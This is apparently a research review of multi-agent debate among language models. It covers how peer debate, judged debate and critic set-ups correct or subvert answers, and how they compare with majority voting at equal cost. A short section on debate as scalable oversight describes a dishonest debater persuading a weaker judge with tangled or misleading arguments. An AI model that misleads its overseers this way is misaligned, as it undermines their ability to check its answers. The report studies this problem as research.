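# Reliability of Multi-Agent Debate and Critique for Factual and Diagnostic Answers

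## Roles in a debate and how its errors are counted

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods for getting one answer from several runs of a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is one call to such a model, or a series of calls, with its own instructions and role. Three agents may run on the same model and differ only in the text they receive. They debate through software that copies one agent's words into another's input. Researchers have tried debate on exam questions, facts about people and diagnoses from written cases. They hope that one agent will catch another's mistake, but the exchange may also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

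### Who speaks and who decides

For example, agents might debate which planet has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. Saturn, whose day lasts about ten and a half hours, is a tempting wrong answer.

In peer debate, all the agents have equal roles. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each agent first answers alone. In each later round, it receives the question again, along with its own previous answer and those of the others, and writes an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the most frequent answer wins. Suppose the first agent correctly answers Jupiter and the other two answer Saturn. A vote now would return Saturn. If the first agent's message gives the two rotation times, the others may switch to Jupiter, and the vote would then return Jupiter. A change from a wrong answer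 to the right one is a correction. But the first agent may instead switch to Saturn. The group's answer is then Saturn, as it would have been without debate, but one agent has gone from right to wrong, which is a subversion at the level of that agent. Some papers count changes in single agents and others count changes in the group's majority, so their figures are not interchangeable.

Debate between assigned advocates needs a judge. One agent must argue for Jupiter and the other for Saturn, whatever the underlying model would have answered by itself. They take turns, and the judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks a side. In the prompts of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater has an answer to defend and writes private reasoning, but the judge reads only a separate public argument. Saturn's advocate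 could point out that both planets are fast-spinning gas giants and that astronomers long disagreed about Saturn's exact period. Both points are true and might persuade a careless judge. Since the advocates never chose their answers, the natural baseline for counting errors is what the judge would have answered without hearing them.

In the last arrangement, a critic challenges a proposer's answer. The proposer says Jupiter. The critic objects that Saturn spins nearly as fast and that gas giants turn at different speeds at different latitudes. The proposer replies that Jupiter takes less than ten hours to rotate at every latitude and Saturn more than ten. A judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer. If the judge chooses Saturn, the exchange has subverted a right answer. If the proposer had begun with Saturn and the critic's objection had led the judge to Jupiter, the exchange would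 have corrected a wrong one.

How a debate turns out depends a good deal on the critic's instructions. Under the prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the critic must take a neutral stance, may object only if it can point to a specific factual or logical fault, and can reply "No errors found." Under forced scepticism, as in an experiment on 302 rare-disease cases, the critic must object however strong the proposed answer is.

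### Debate to supervise and debate to answer

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, but they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

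Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports but can weigh each point as it comes up. A debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both sides play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. In the idealised mathematics, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems thought to be far larger than the class whose solutions the judge could check unaided. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The debaters competed to sway its classification by revealing pixels, and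 with six pixels revealed, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

This purpose is now called scalable oversight, in which a less capable evaluator oversees a more capable model. One known difficulty is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one has no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces this difficulty to work by Barnes and Christiano in 2020.

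*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the peer debate described above, which instead aims to improve the models' own answers without a supervisor. The debates mostly used three agents and two rounds, and all agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of subjects, accuracy rose from 63.9% for one agent to 71.1% after debate, but fell to 57.7% when a single agent reviewed its own answer. On short biographies of 524 computer scientists, the share of reference facts that the text got right rose from 66.0% to 73.8%, as scored by ChatGPT.

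These figures made peer debate popular, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The stated uncertainty on each MMLU figure is nearly five points, against a gain of about seven. Du and colleagues also left a majority vote out of their factual tests because, they said, the agents' answers were hard to compare. That reason is fair for biographies but hardly applies to MMLU, where every answer is a letter. On grade-school mathematics, a majority vote raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0% and debate reached 85.0%, so half of the gain there required no exchange between agents. They also observed that debates usually ended in agreement, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then affirmed with confidence.

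Qian (2026) draws a similar distinction between the two purposes in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* An oversight experiment tests whether the judge does better with the debate than without it, and the debaters usually have more ability than the judge or access to a text it lacks. An answer-generation experiment tests whether a group of agents beats the same model working alone. Irving and colleagues' classifier could gain thirty points because it had access to almost none of the image. A judge that has the same patient record and runs on the same model as the debaters has much less to learn from them.

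### When corrections outweigh subversions

Both purposes share one piece of bookkeeping. Let A be the accuracy before the exchange, s the subversion rate (the share of right answers that the exchange turns wrong) and c the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that it turns right). The right answers at the end are those that survived plus those that the exchange repaired:

final accuracy = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)c

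Subtract A, and the change in accuracy is (1 − A)c − As. The exchange breaks even when the two terms are equal, (1 − A)c = As, which rearranges to

c/s = A/(1 − A)

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that the identity is exact accounting, not a model of behaviour. It holds for any set of questions whose answers have been marked before and after.

At A = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so c only has to equal s. At A = 0.9, it is 9, so the exchange must correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The next example uses a hypothetical critic with c = 0.30 and s = 0.10 on 100-question sets of varying difficulty.

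| Starting accuracy | c/s needed to break even | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 15 | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 3 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 87% |

The critic is equally good on both sets, but it improves accuracy on the hard set, where there are many errors to find, and reduces it on the easy set, where nearly every answer was already right. At a starting accuracy of 95%, if the critic turns more than 1/19 (about 5%) of correct answers into wrong ones, accuracy must fall even if it repairs every error.

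Extra rounds do not fix this. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy moves steadily towards c/(c + s), which is 75% for this critic. A group that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then to about 80%, and continues towards 75%. Constant rates are a strong assumption, since an agent surely responds to how many of its peers disagree with it.

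The rates at which models fix wrong answers and lose right ones also vary with question difficulty. A strong model should keep more of its right answers on easy questions, which would make a net gain easier, but its few remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested single models reviewing their own work. A DeepSeek model with 94% starting accuracy fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8%. At 94% accuracy, a model must fix errors at nearly 16 times the rate it loses right answers to break even, so the DeepSeek model would become less accurate overall if it lost more than about 1% of its right answers.

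Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had already published an equivalent identity, also for single models revising their own answers. On MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 49.6% of its errors but abandoned 11.6% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. The first rate was 4.3 times the second, and it needed to be 5.4 times the second to keep accuracy from falling. They also varied the instructions given to a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. When they simply asked the MMLU questions again, it fixed 13.1% of its errors and lost 5.1% of its right answers. When the prompt told it to look for faults, it fixed 26.0% and lost 28.9%. Given the model's starting accuracy of 62.2%, the identity yields an accuracy of 64% after asking again and about 54% after the fault-finding prompt.

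A small net change in accuracy can hide larger changes in both directions. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports a debate among three copies of GLM-4.6 on 200 questions. The majority was right on 152 questions before the debate and 151 after it. The debate lost 6 of the 152 right majorities and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong ones.

Before-and-after totals don't show how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were subverted. Reitich's example is a well-known result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Those totals fit anything from 8 subversions with no corrections to 17 subversions with 9 corrections. The rates are also specific to a set-up rather than to a model. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral on 500 arithmetic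 problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When he gave Mistral a solution by Llama, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

If the scoring software cannot read an answer because of its format, the answer counts as wrong, and a readable second version counts as a correction even though the answer itself has not changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in its tests of small and mid-sized models revising their own answers, essentially all of the change in accuracy came from formatting.

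### Answers never found and answers thrown away

A debate can reach a wrong answer in two ways that call for different remedies. In a retrieval failure, the right answer never appears in the exchange. For example, if the right answer is Jupiter but all three agents say Saturn or Neptune, a judge who must choose among their answers cannot pick Jupiter. Better knowledge or a search tool addresses this kind of failure. In an adjudication failure, some agent gives the right answer but the group or the judge settles on a different one, which only a better way of deciding addresses.

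*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) offers a way to measure the split between retrieval and adjudication failures. On a hard subset of MMLU, at least one Llama-3.1-8B agent produced the right answer to 69.3% of the questions, but the team's final accuracy was 45.0%. So about 31% of the questions were retrieval failures and another 24% were adjudication failures. The proportions vary a great deal. For *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), researchers sorted 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. In only 17% did a right answer appear and the final selection miss it. That figure probably undercounts adjudication failures, because the researchers put agents who held the right answer and then conformed to a wrong consensus in a separate category.

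### What to compare a debate with

Every rate above needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline has decided many published results.

The obvious baseline for a debate is one agent answering once, and it has to run on the same model as the debate. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the panel of agents had a large advantage on one dataset over a single smaller model, but a small disadvantage when a reasoning model replaced that single model. Even when the model is the same, this comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of making more attempts at the question.

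Comparing a debate with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers separates the effect of the discussion from the effect of pooling several answers. Wynn and colleagues compare a vote on the agents' first answers, taken before any agent has read another's, with a vote at the end of the debate. Any difference between the two votes is due to the discussion.

But the debate still costs more than that vote, because each agent writes again and has to read the others. So a fair test also needs a comparison at equal cost in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out the exchange rate. With K agents and T rounds, counting the first, one debate costs as much as

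KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single question and answer. The first term counts the calls and the second the reading of other agents' messages. For three agents, two rounds and a question as long as its answer (r = 0.5), that comes to 6 + 3 = 9. Whoever can afford that debate can afford a vote among nine answers, not three.

A baseline that matches the debate with fewer resources is enough to rule out a gain from talking, but a claim that talking helped needs a baseline that used at least as many resources as the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this standard to nine published studies. Of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one agent, 53 showed no gain when the system was compared with a set of sampled answers instead. This fits the finding that voting explains most of the benefit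 when copies of one model debate exam questions. A single agent that thinks for longer is also a strong baseline. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning tokens on questions that require chaining several facts together. With Qwen3, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, the single agent consistently matched or beat the multi-agent systems.

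## Copies of one model debating exam questions

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared peer debate with a majority vote on the same agents' first answers.

Each group had five copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. The groups answered seven sets of questions: 100 generated sums, 300 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 272 professional medicine questions and 126 formal logic questions from MMLU, and 300 questions each from HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF it is to choose which of two texts is more helpful and less harmful.

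Choi and colleagues tried three layouts. In the decentralised layout, every agent reads all the latest responses. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of them. In the centralised layout, one agent gathers the responses and writes the update. The debates ran for two, three or five rounds after the first answers.

Averaged over the seven sets, a single Qwen answer was right 72.1% of the time, the best debate 73.8% and the plain vote 76.9%. For Llama the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also took far less computation. If a question is as long as its answer, then by the formula in the previous section even a two-round decentralised debate among five agents takes as much computation as about 35 independent answers, and the vote used five.

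However, the results varied by test set. Qwen's best debate scored 23 points below the vote on the sums and five points below it on GSM8K, but 1.3 points above it on the other five sets taken together. Llama's best debate was behind the vote on those five sets too, by 1.5 points. The safest reading is that debate seriously harmed Qwen's arithmetic and made little difference elsewhere.

How the software reads the agents' answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its final answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K with Qwen, the vote then scored 94.0% and the two-round debate 88.7%. When they used the older answer-reading method of Du and colleagues instead, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may rest on similar errors in reading answers.

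### The professional medicine questions

The medical questions are closest to diagnosis, and they are also where debate did best for Qwen.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| Decentralised, 2 rounds | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Decentralised, 3 rounds | 80.5% | 76.8% |
| Decentralised, 5 rounds | 80.5% | 74.6% |
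| Sparse, 2 rounds | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Sparse, 3 rounds | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Sparse, 5 rounds | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Centralised, 2 rounds | 81.6% | 69.5% |
| Centralised, 3 rounds | 81.6% | 65.1% |
| Centralised, 5 rounds | 81.3% | 58.5% |

With Qwen, every debate beats the vote, but only by three to six questions out of 272, while with Llama every debate loses to it by five to 64. Llama does worst in the centralised layout after five rounds, scoring 16 points below a single answer. One agent writes the update in that layout, so its mistakes probably reach the whole group and leave no independent answers to outvote them.

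Qwen's small advantage from debate did not recur in a second test. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same two models on the same part of MMLU, with five agents and five rounds. Qwen scored 80.6% by vote and 73.4% after debate, and Llama scored 80.9% and 77.2%. Qwen's earlier advantage was only a few questions and became a seven-point loss in another laboratory, so it is not a sound basis for a diagnostic system.

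### Why a vote helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority vote is right when at least three agents are right. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%, the chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵ = 16.8%. These add up to 83.7%, so voting without any discussion is nearly 14 points more accurate than a single agent.

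With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other option. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as agents are added, provided the right answer is the model's most probable one. This guarantee applies only when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. The example would need 13 agents, so the guarantee doesn't cover its five. A second version of the theorem, for agents that are right more than half the time, covers groups of any size, but it guarantees only 33% accuracy for these five.

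By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If each agent is right 30% of the time, the vote is right only 16.3% of the time. A model that scores 70% on a benchmark can still be wrong more often than right on some of the questions. Suppose it always gets half the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. A single answer is then right 70% of the time on average, but the vote is right only 65.9% of the time.

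Votes probably help so unevenly because they can correct random slips but not errors that all the copies share. On the generated sums, a vote raised Qwen's score from 81.4% to 99.0%, as one would expect if its errors were random. On professional medicine, a vote raised it only from 78.7% to 79.4%. If Qwen had the same 78.7% chance of answering each medical question correctly, a vote of five would have scored at least 93%. Qwen must therefore give the same wrong answer repeatedly to many of the medical questions.

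### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. They give each agent a Dirichlet belief, described by a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives a particular answer is that answer's number divided by the total. For example, an agent with a belief of (3, 2), where the first number is for the right answer, answers correctly with probability 3/5.

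For each answer it reads, the agent adds one to the matching number. Suppose all five agents start from (3, 2) and each reads all five answers, including its own. If four are right, each agent's belief becomes (7, 3), and it answers correctly with probability 0.7. If only one is right, the belief becomes (4, 6) and the probability drops to 0.4.

| Right answers among the five | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer | Accuracy of a new vote |
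|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |

Weight each new belief by its chance and the average comes out at exactly 0.6, where it started. To see that this is no accident, let p be the belief in the right answer, S the total of the agent's numbers and n the number of answers that it reads. The number for the right answer is then pS. If each answer is right with probability p, the agent expects to add np to that number, and it certainly adds n to the total. The expected new belief is

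(pS + np)/(S + n) = p

The same holds in every later round. This makes the process a martingale, which means that its value may rise or fall, but its expected next value always equals its current value. In the accounting identity, the corrections and subversions of single agents cancel on average.

The theorem concerns how often an agent is right, but the experiment scores the vote, and one can change without the other. At a belief of 0.6, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the figure is 66.7%, found by averaging the last column of the table with the same weights. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the vote is slightly less accurate because all five agents have moved in the same direction in response to the same five answers.

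When the model leans towards the wrong answer, the effect reverses. With a belief of (2, 3), debate raises the accuracy of the vote from 31.7% to 33.3%. Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate the theorem when they describe it as a proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation. Even in this simple model, debate can beat the vote by a very small margin on questions the group would probably have got wrong.

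### Do real agents only count answers?

The derivation assumes that agents respond only to how many peers hold each answer. In the experiment, they read whole responses, including the reasoning. If a sound argument persuades more often than an unsound one, belief should drift towards the right answer, which is the purpose of debate. The theorem rules this out by assumption, so it shows only that debate is useless among agents that respond only to the number of peers holding each answer.

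Choi and colleagues tested this by tracking the average accuracy of the five agents from round to round. They call the results essentially flat, but this is true of only some of them. On professional medicine, the Qwen agents stayed between 80.1% and 80.3% for all five rounds. On formal logic, their accuracy fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth.

A larger problem is that the lines start at round 1. In the paper's notation the first answers are round 0, so by that numbering the agents have already read one another's answers by round 1. The single-answer scores show how the agents performed before that.

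| Question set and model | Single answer | Average agent after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sums, Qwen | 81.4% | 54.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 87.1% | 77.4% |
| Professional medicine, Qwen | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 73.9% | 65.5% |
| Professional medicine, Llama | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The first exchange changed accuracy substantially, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 27 points, far more than chance would explain. Real agents evidently do not just count answers neutrally when they first read their peers' responses, though most of them behave much as if they did afterwards. The signs of the changes also match the medical results above, where debate helped Qwen a little and hurt Llama.

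The other assumption is that an agent's peers are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. It can fail in the sparse layout, even when the agents run on the same model, because agents with different neighbours soon hold different beliefs. Choi and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning single rounds of sparse debate on formal logic five times each. In all six comparisons, the expected accuracy after a round was within 2.3 points of the accuracy before it, so the theorem roughly held there.

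Agents of unequal ability violate the assumption. For example, two agents with beliefs of (4, 1) and (2, 3) are right with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, so on average 1.2 of their two answers are right. After each agent reads both answers, the stronger agent's expected probability of being right falls to 0.74 and the weaker one's rises to 0.46. Their average stays at 0.6, so the group gains nothing in this model, and anyone relying on the stronger agent does worse.

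### Favouring right answers, with and without the answer key

If neutral updating is the problem, one remedy is to bias the updates towards correct answers. Choi and colleagues first did this with an oracle that locks in an agent's answer once it is correct. In five-round decentralised debates, Qwen's average score rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, and its formal logic score from 50.0% to 68.3%.

This rule needs the answer key, so nobody could use it on a question whose answer is unknown. Choi and colleagues present it as an upper bound on what such a tilt could achieve. The bound is generous because the rule also preserves lucky guesses. An agent picking at random among four options would choose the correct one at least once in six attempts 82% of the time, and the rule would keep that answer.

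Choi and colleagues then tested two rules that use the majority's answer in place of the answer key, so neither requires knowing the correct answer. Under the "conformist" rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the "follower" rule, an agent adopts the previous majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. In the same five-round debates, the conformist rule scored 75.2% and the follower rule 75.8%, well above ordinary debate. But the plain vote scored 76.9%, and neither rule matched it in any layout or at any debate length the researchers tried. Both rules pull the debate back towards the vote, so they seem unlikely to do much better than the vote.

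### Larger models and mixed groups

With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. Both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. The 32B model's single answers scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, which is oddly low for a stronger model, since the 7B model scored 87.1%. Perhaps some answers exceeded the 512-token limit or lacked the required format. If so, part of the vote's 19-point gain over a single answer comes from ignoring answers that the software couldn't read.

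Choi and colleagues also ran three GPT-4 agents on four of the sets. Debate was ahead by at most 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA, level on HellaSwag, and behind on the arithmetic questions and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* reports that, on mathematics, debate had only a limited advantage over giving one agent more computation, and that it became more useful as problems got harder and models got weaker. This suggests that a stronger model would gain less from debate on the same questions, though it may also face harder ones.

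Choi and colleagues formed mixed groups by giving copies of Qwen2.5-7B different personas. On professional medicine, a group that included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 82.4% by vote and 84.2% in its best debate, a difference of five questions. On GSM8K, a group that included a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by vote and 89.0% in its best debate. A persona changes how a model writes and perhaps what it attends to, but it adds no medical knowledge.

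Groups of different underlying models are a better test, but the evidence on them conflicts. Across five debate methods, nine benchmarks and four underlying models, debate did not reliably beat one agent reasoning step by step or a vote among its samples, even when the debate used more computation. Mixing different models improved debate significantly. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, however, found little benefit from diverse agents on mathematics. A mixed group can also improve because one of its members is better than the rest. Only a comparison with a vote among the same models, or with the best of them alone, would show whether the discussion contributed anything.

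### Diverse starts and calibrated confidence

Zhu and colleagues accept the martingale result for ordinary debate and try to escape it with two changes.

The first is a more varied set of opening answers. The software samples ten answers and picks five that include as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one right opening answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Debates with no right opening answer, which this report calls retrieval failures, fell by more than half.

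Final accuracy barely improved. With diverse openings alone, debate beat the plain vote by at most 4.5 points, and on the full MMLU it lost by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Most of the correct answers that diverse openings added to the debate still did not win, so the failures had largely shifted from not finding the right answer to not choosing it. This is not surprising, since selecting for variety discards information about which answer was most common. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diverse openings help assumes that success becomes no less likely as the number of distinct answers grows, which is most of what they needed to show. In their data on ordinary debate, the correlation between initial diversity and the gain from debate was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so diversity accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in that gain.

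In the second change, which concerns adjudication, each agent attaches a confidence from 0 to 10 to its answer, and the others take it into account. In the mathematical model, a confident answer adds more than one to the count and a hesitant answer adds less. If an agent again starts with the belief (3, 2) and sees three right answers weighted 1.2 each and two wrong ones weighted 0.8 each, its belief becomes (6.6, 3.6), and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.65. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the truth rises on average whenever confident answers are more often right than hesitant ones.

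Language models tend to be confident even when they are wrong, so they have to be trained to match their confidence to whether they are right. Zhu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the agents for high confidence in right answers, low confidence in wrong ones, and right answers after reading the other agents' responses. The debate itself needs no answer key, but the training needs many questions with known answers.

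| Question set | Qwen: vote | Qwen: both changes | Llama: vote | Llama: both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 80.6% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Formal logic | 54.8% | 61.9% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| All of MMLU | 76.4% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| GPQA | 33.5% | 36.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |

With both changes, debate beat the vote in all 16 combinations of model and question set. The agents had not trained on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so their result there did not come from having learned that set. Confidence itself also seems to matter, because accuracy was lower in 15 of the 16 combinations when Zhu and colleagues trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding calibrated confidence.

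This is the best evidence here that copies of one model can gain from debating, but the comparison favours debate. The diverse start uses ten samples, while the vote uses five, and the later debate rounds add more. The vote also appears to use the untrained model, so part of the gain may come from the training. A fairer comparison would be a larger vote among the trained agents, weighted by each agent's stated confidence. If that vote did equally well, calibration would explain the gain, and debate would only be using more computation to get the same result.

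### Debate and voting at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents (2026)* tested debate on 23 small models, using three agents and three rounds, or nine calls per question. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. It had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, even though, by the earlier formula, the debate used as much compute as about 15 such answers.

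The paper also varied the number of rounds in ten mixed teams. Accuracy was 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through round five. In Choi and colleagues' data, the first exchange also caused most of the change, though often for the worse.

*Think More or Read More? (2026)* compared debate with voting at the same token budget, using six budgets from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each method used its best group size, which was 13 or 21. Debate scored between 93.7% and 94.3%, and voting between 93.7% and 94.1%. The differences ranged from 0.4 points in favour of voting to 0.7 points in favour of debate, and each was smaller than its stated uncertainty. Both methods scored close to the maximum, which left little room for either to do better than the other.

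The same paper compared debate with a single agent allowed a much longer chain of reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 0.2 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.9 points higher with Falcon3-7B. A vote among independent answers had the same advantage over the single agent, so for these models the gain came from making several attempts instead of one long one, not from the messages between agents.

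Debate also gives each agent a chance to revise its answer, which might help even if the agent ignored the others. *The Cost of Consensus* tests this separately by having agents revise their answers without seeing any others. On its hard subset of MMLU, agents revising alone for three rounds scored 66.7% with a Qwen model, 65.3% with Ministral and 47.7% with Llama. Debate, in which agents also read each other's answers, lowered the scores to 60.7%, 62.0% and 45.0% respectively and used between 2.2 and 2.8 times as many tokens.

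Debate can help on some questions even when it ties with voting on average. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases (2026)* compared the two methods on open models under the same budget ceiling and found debate very slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The paper also tested whether a controller could predict the wins and reserve debate for those questions, using only three sampled answers to each. The controller could identify questions on which debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help.

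## Correct agents facing a wrong majority

Several weak agents can outvote a strong one in a group of different models. Wynn and colleagues tested such groups with three small models from 2023 and 2024. Working alone on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Groups of three voted on 100 questions from each of three question sets, debated for two rounds and voted again. The researchers repeated the test with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each group's vote before and after the debate.

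| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
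| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

With three more single-model groups included, debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Wynn and colleagues stress that accuracy can fall even where stronger models outnumber weaker ones. The groups with two GPT agents are weak evidence for this, because all their changes are within the stated uncertainty. The group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent is better evidence, because it lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on each dataset. On MMLU, its debates changed about eight more group answers per 100 questions from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the group ended 12 points below a single Llama agent. But a group of three Llama agents also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so the weaker member probably accounts for only about half of the loss.

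The scores before debate depend on how the software handles split votes. One GPT agent and two Mistral agents scored 90.2% on GSM8K, although a single Mistral agent scored 34.2%. At 34.2% each, at least one of the two Mistral agents was right on at most 68.4% of the questions. The rest of the score must come from questions on which the Mistral agents gave different wrong numbers, or unreadable ones, and the software chose GPT's answer. Two weak agents do little harm when their errors differ, but during debate they may settle on the same error and outvote the right answer.

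Accuracy often fell further as the debate went on, most clearly on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Most agents that began wrong stayed wrong, and individual agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. These switches to wrong answers were more common in the second round than in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents shared it.

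Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The instruction did not significantly reduce subversions, and in many cases subversions increased.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If both peers disagree with an agent, either it alone is right (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063) or it alone is wrong (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147). Its answer is therefore right only 30% of the time, and an agent whose only goal is a correct answer should switch. If it is instead right 80% of the time overall and each peer only 60%, the two probabilities are 0.128 and 0.072, and it should keep its answer. Wynn and colleagues' prompt presented the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" without indicating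 which agents were stronger, and a reward for being right doesn't supply that information.

### Puzzles with checkable arguments

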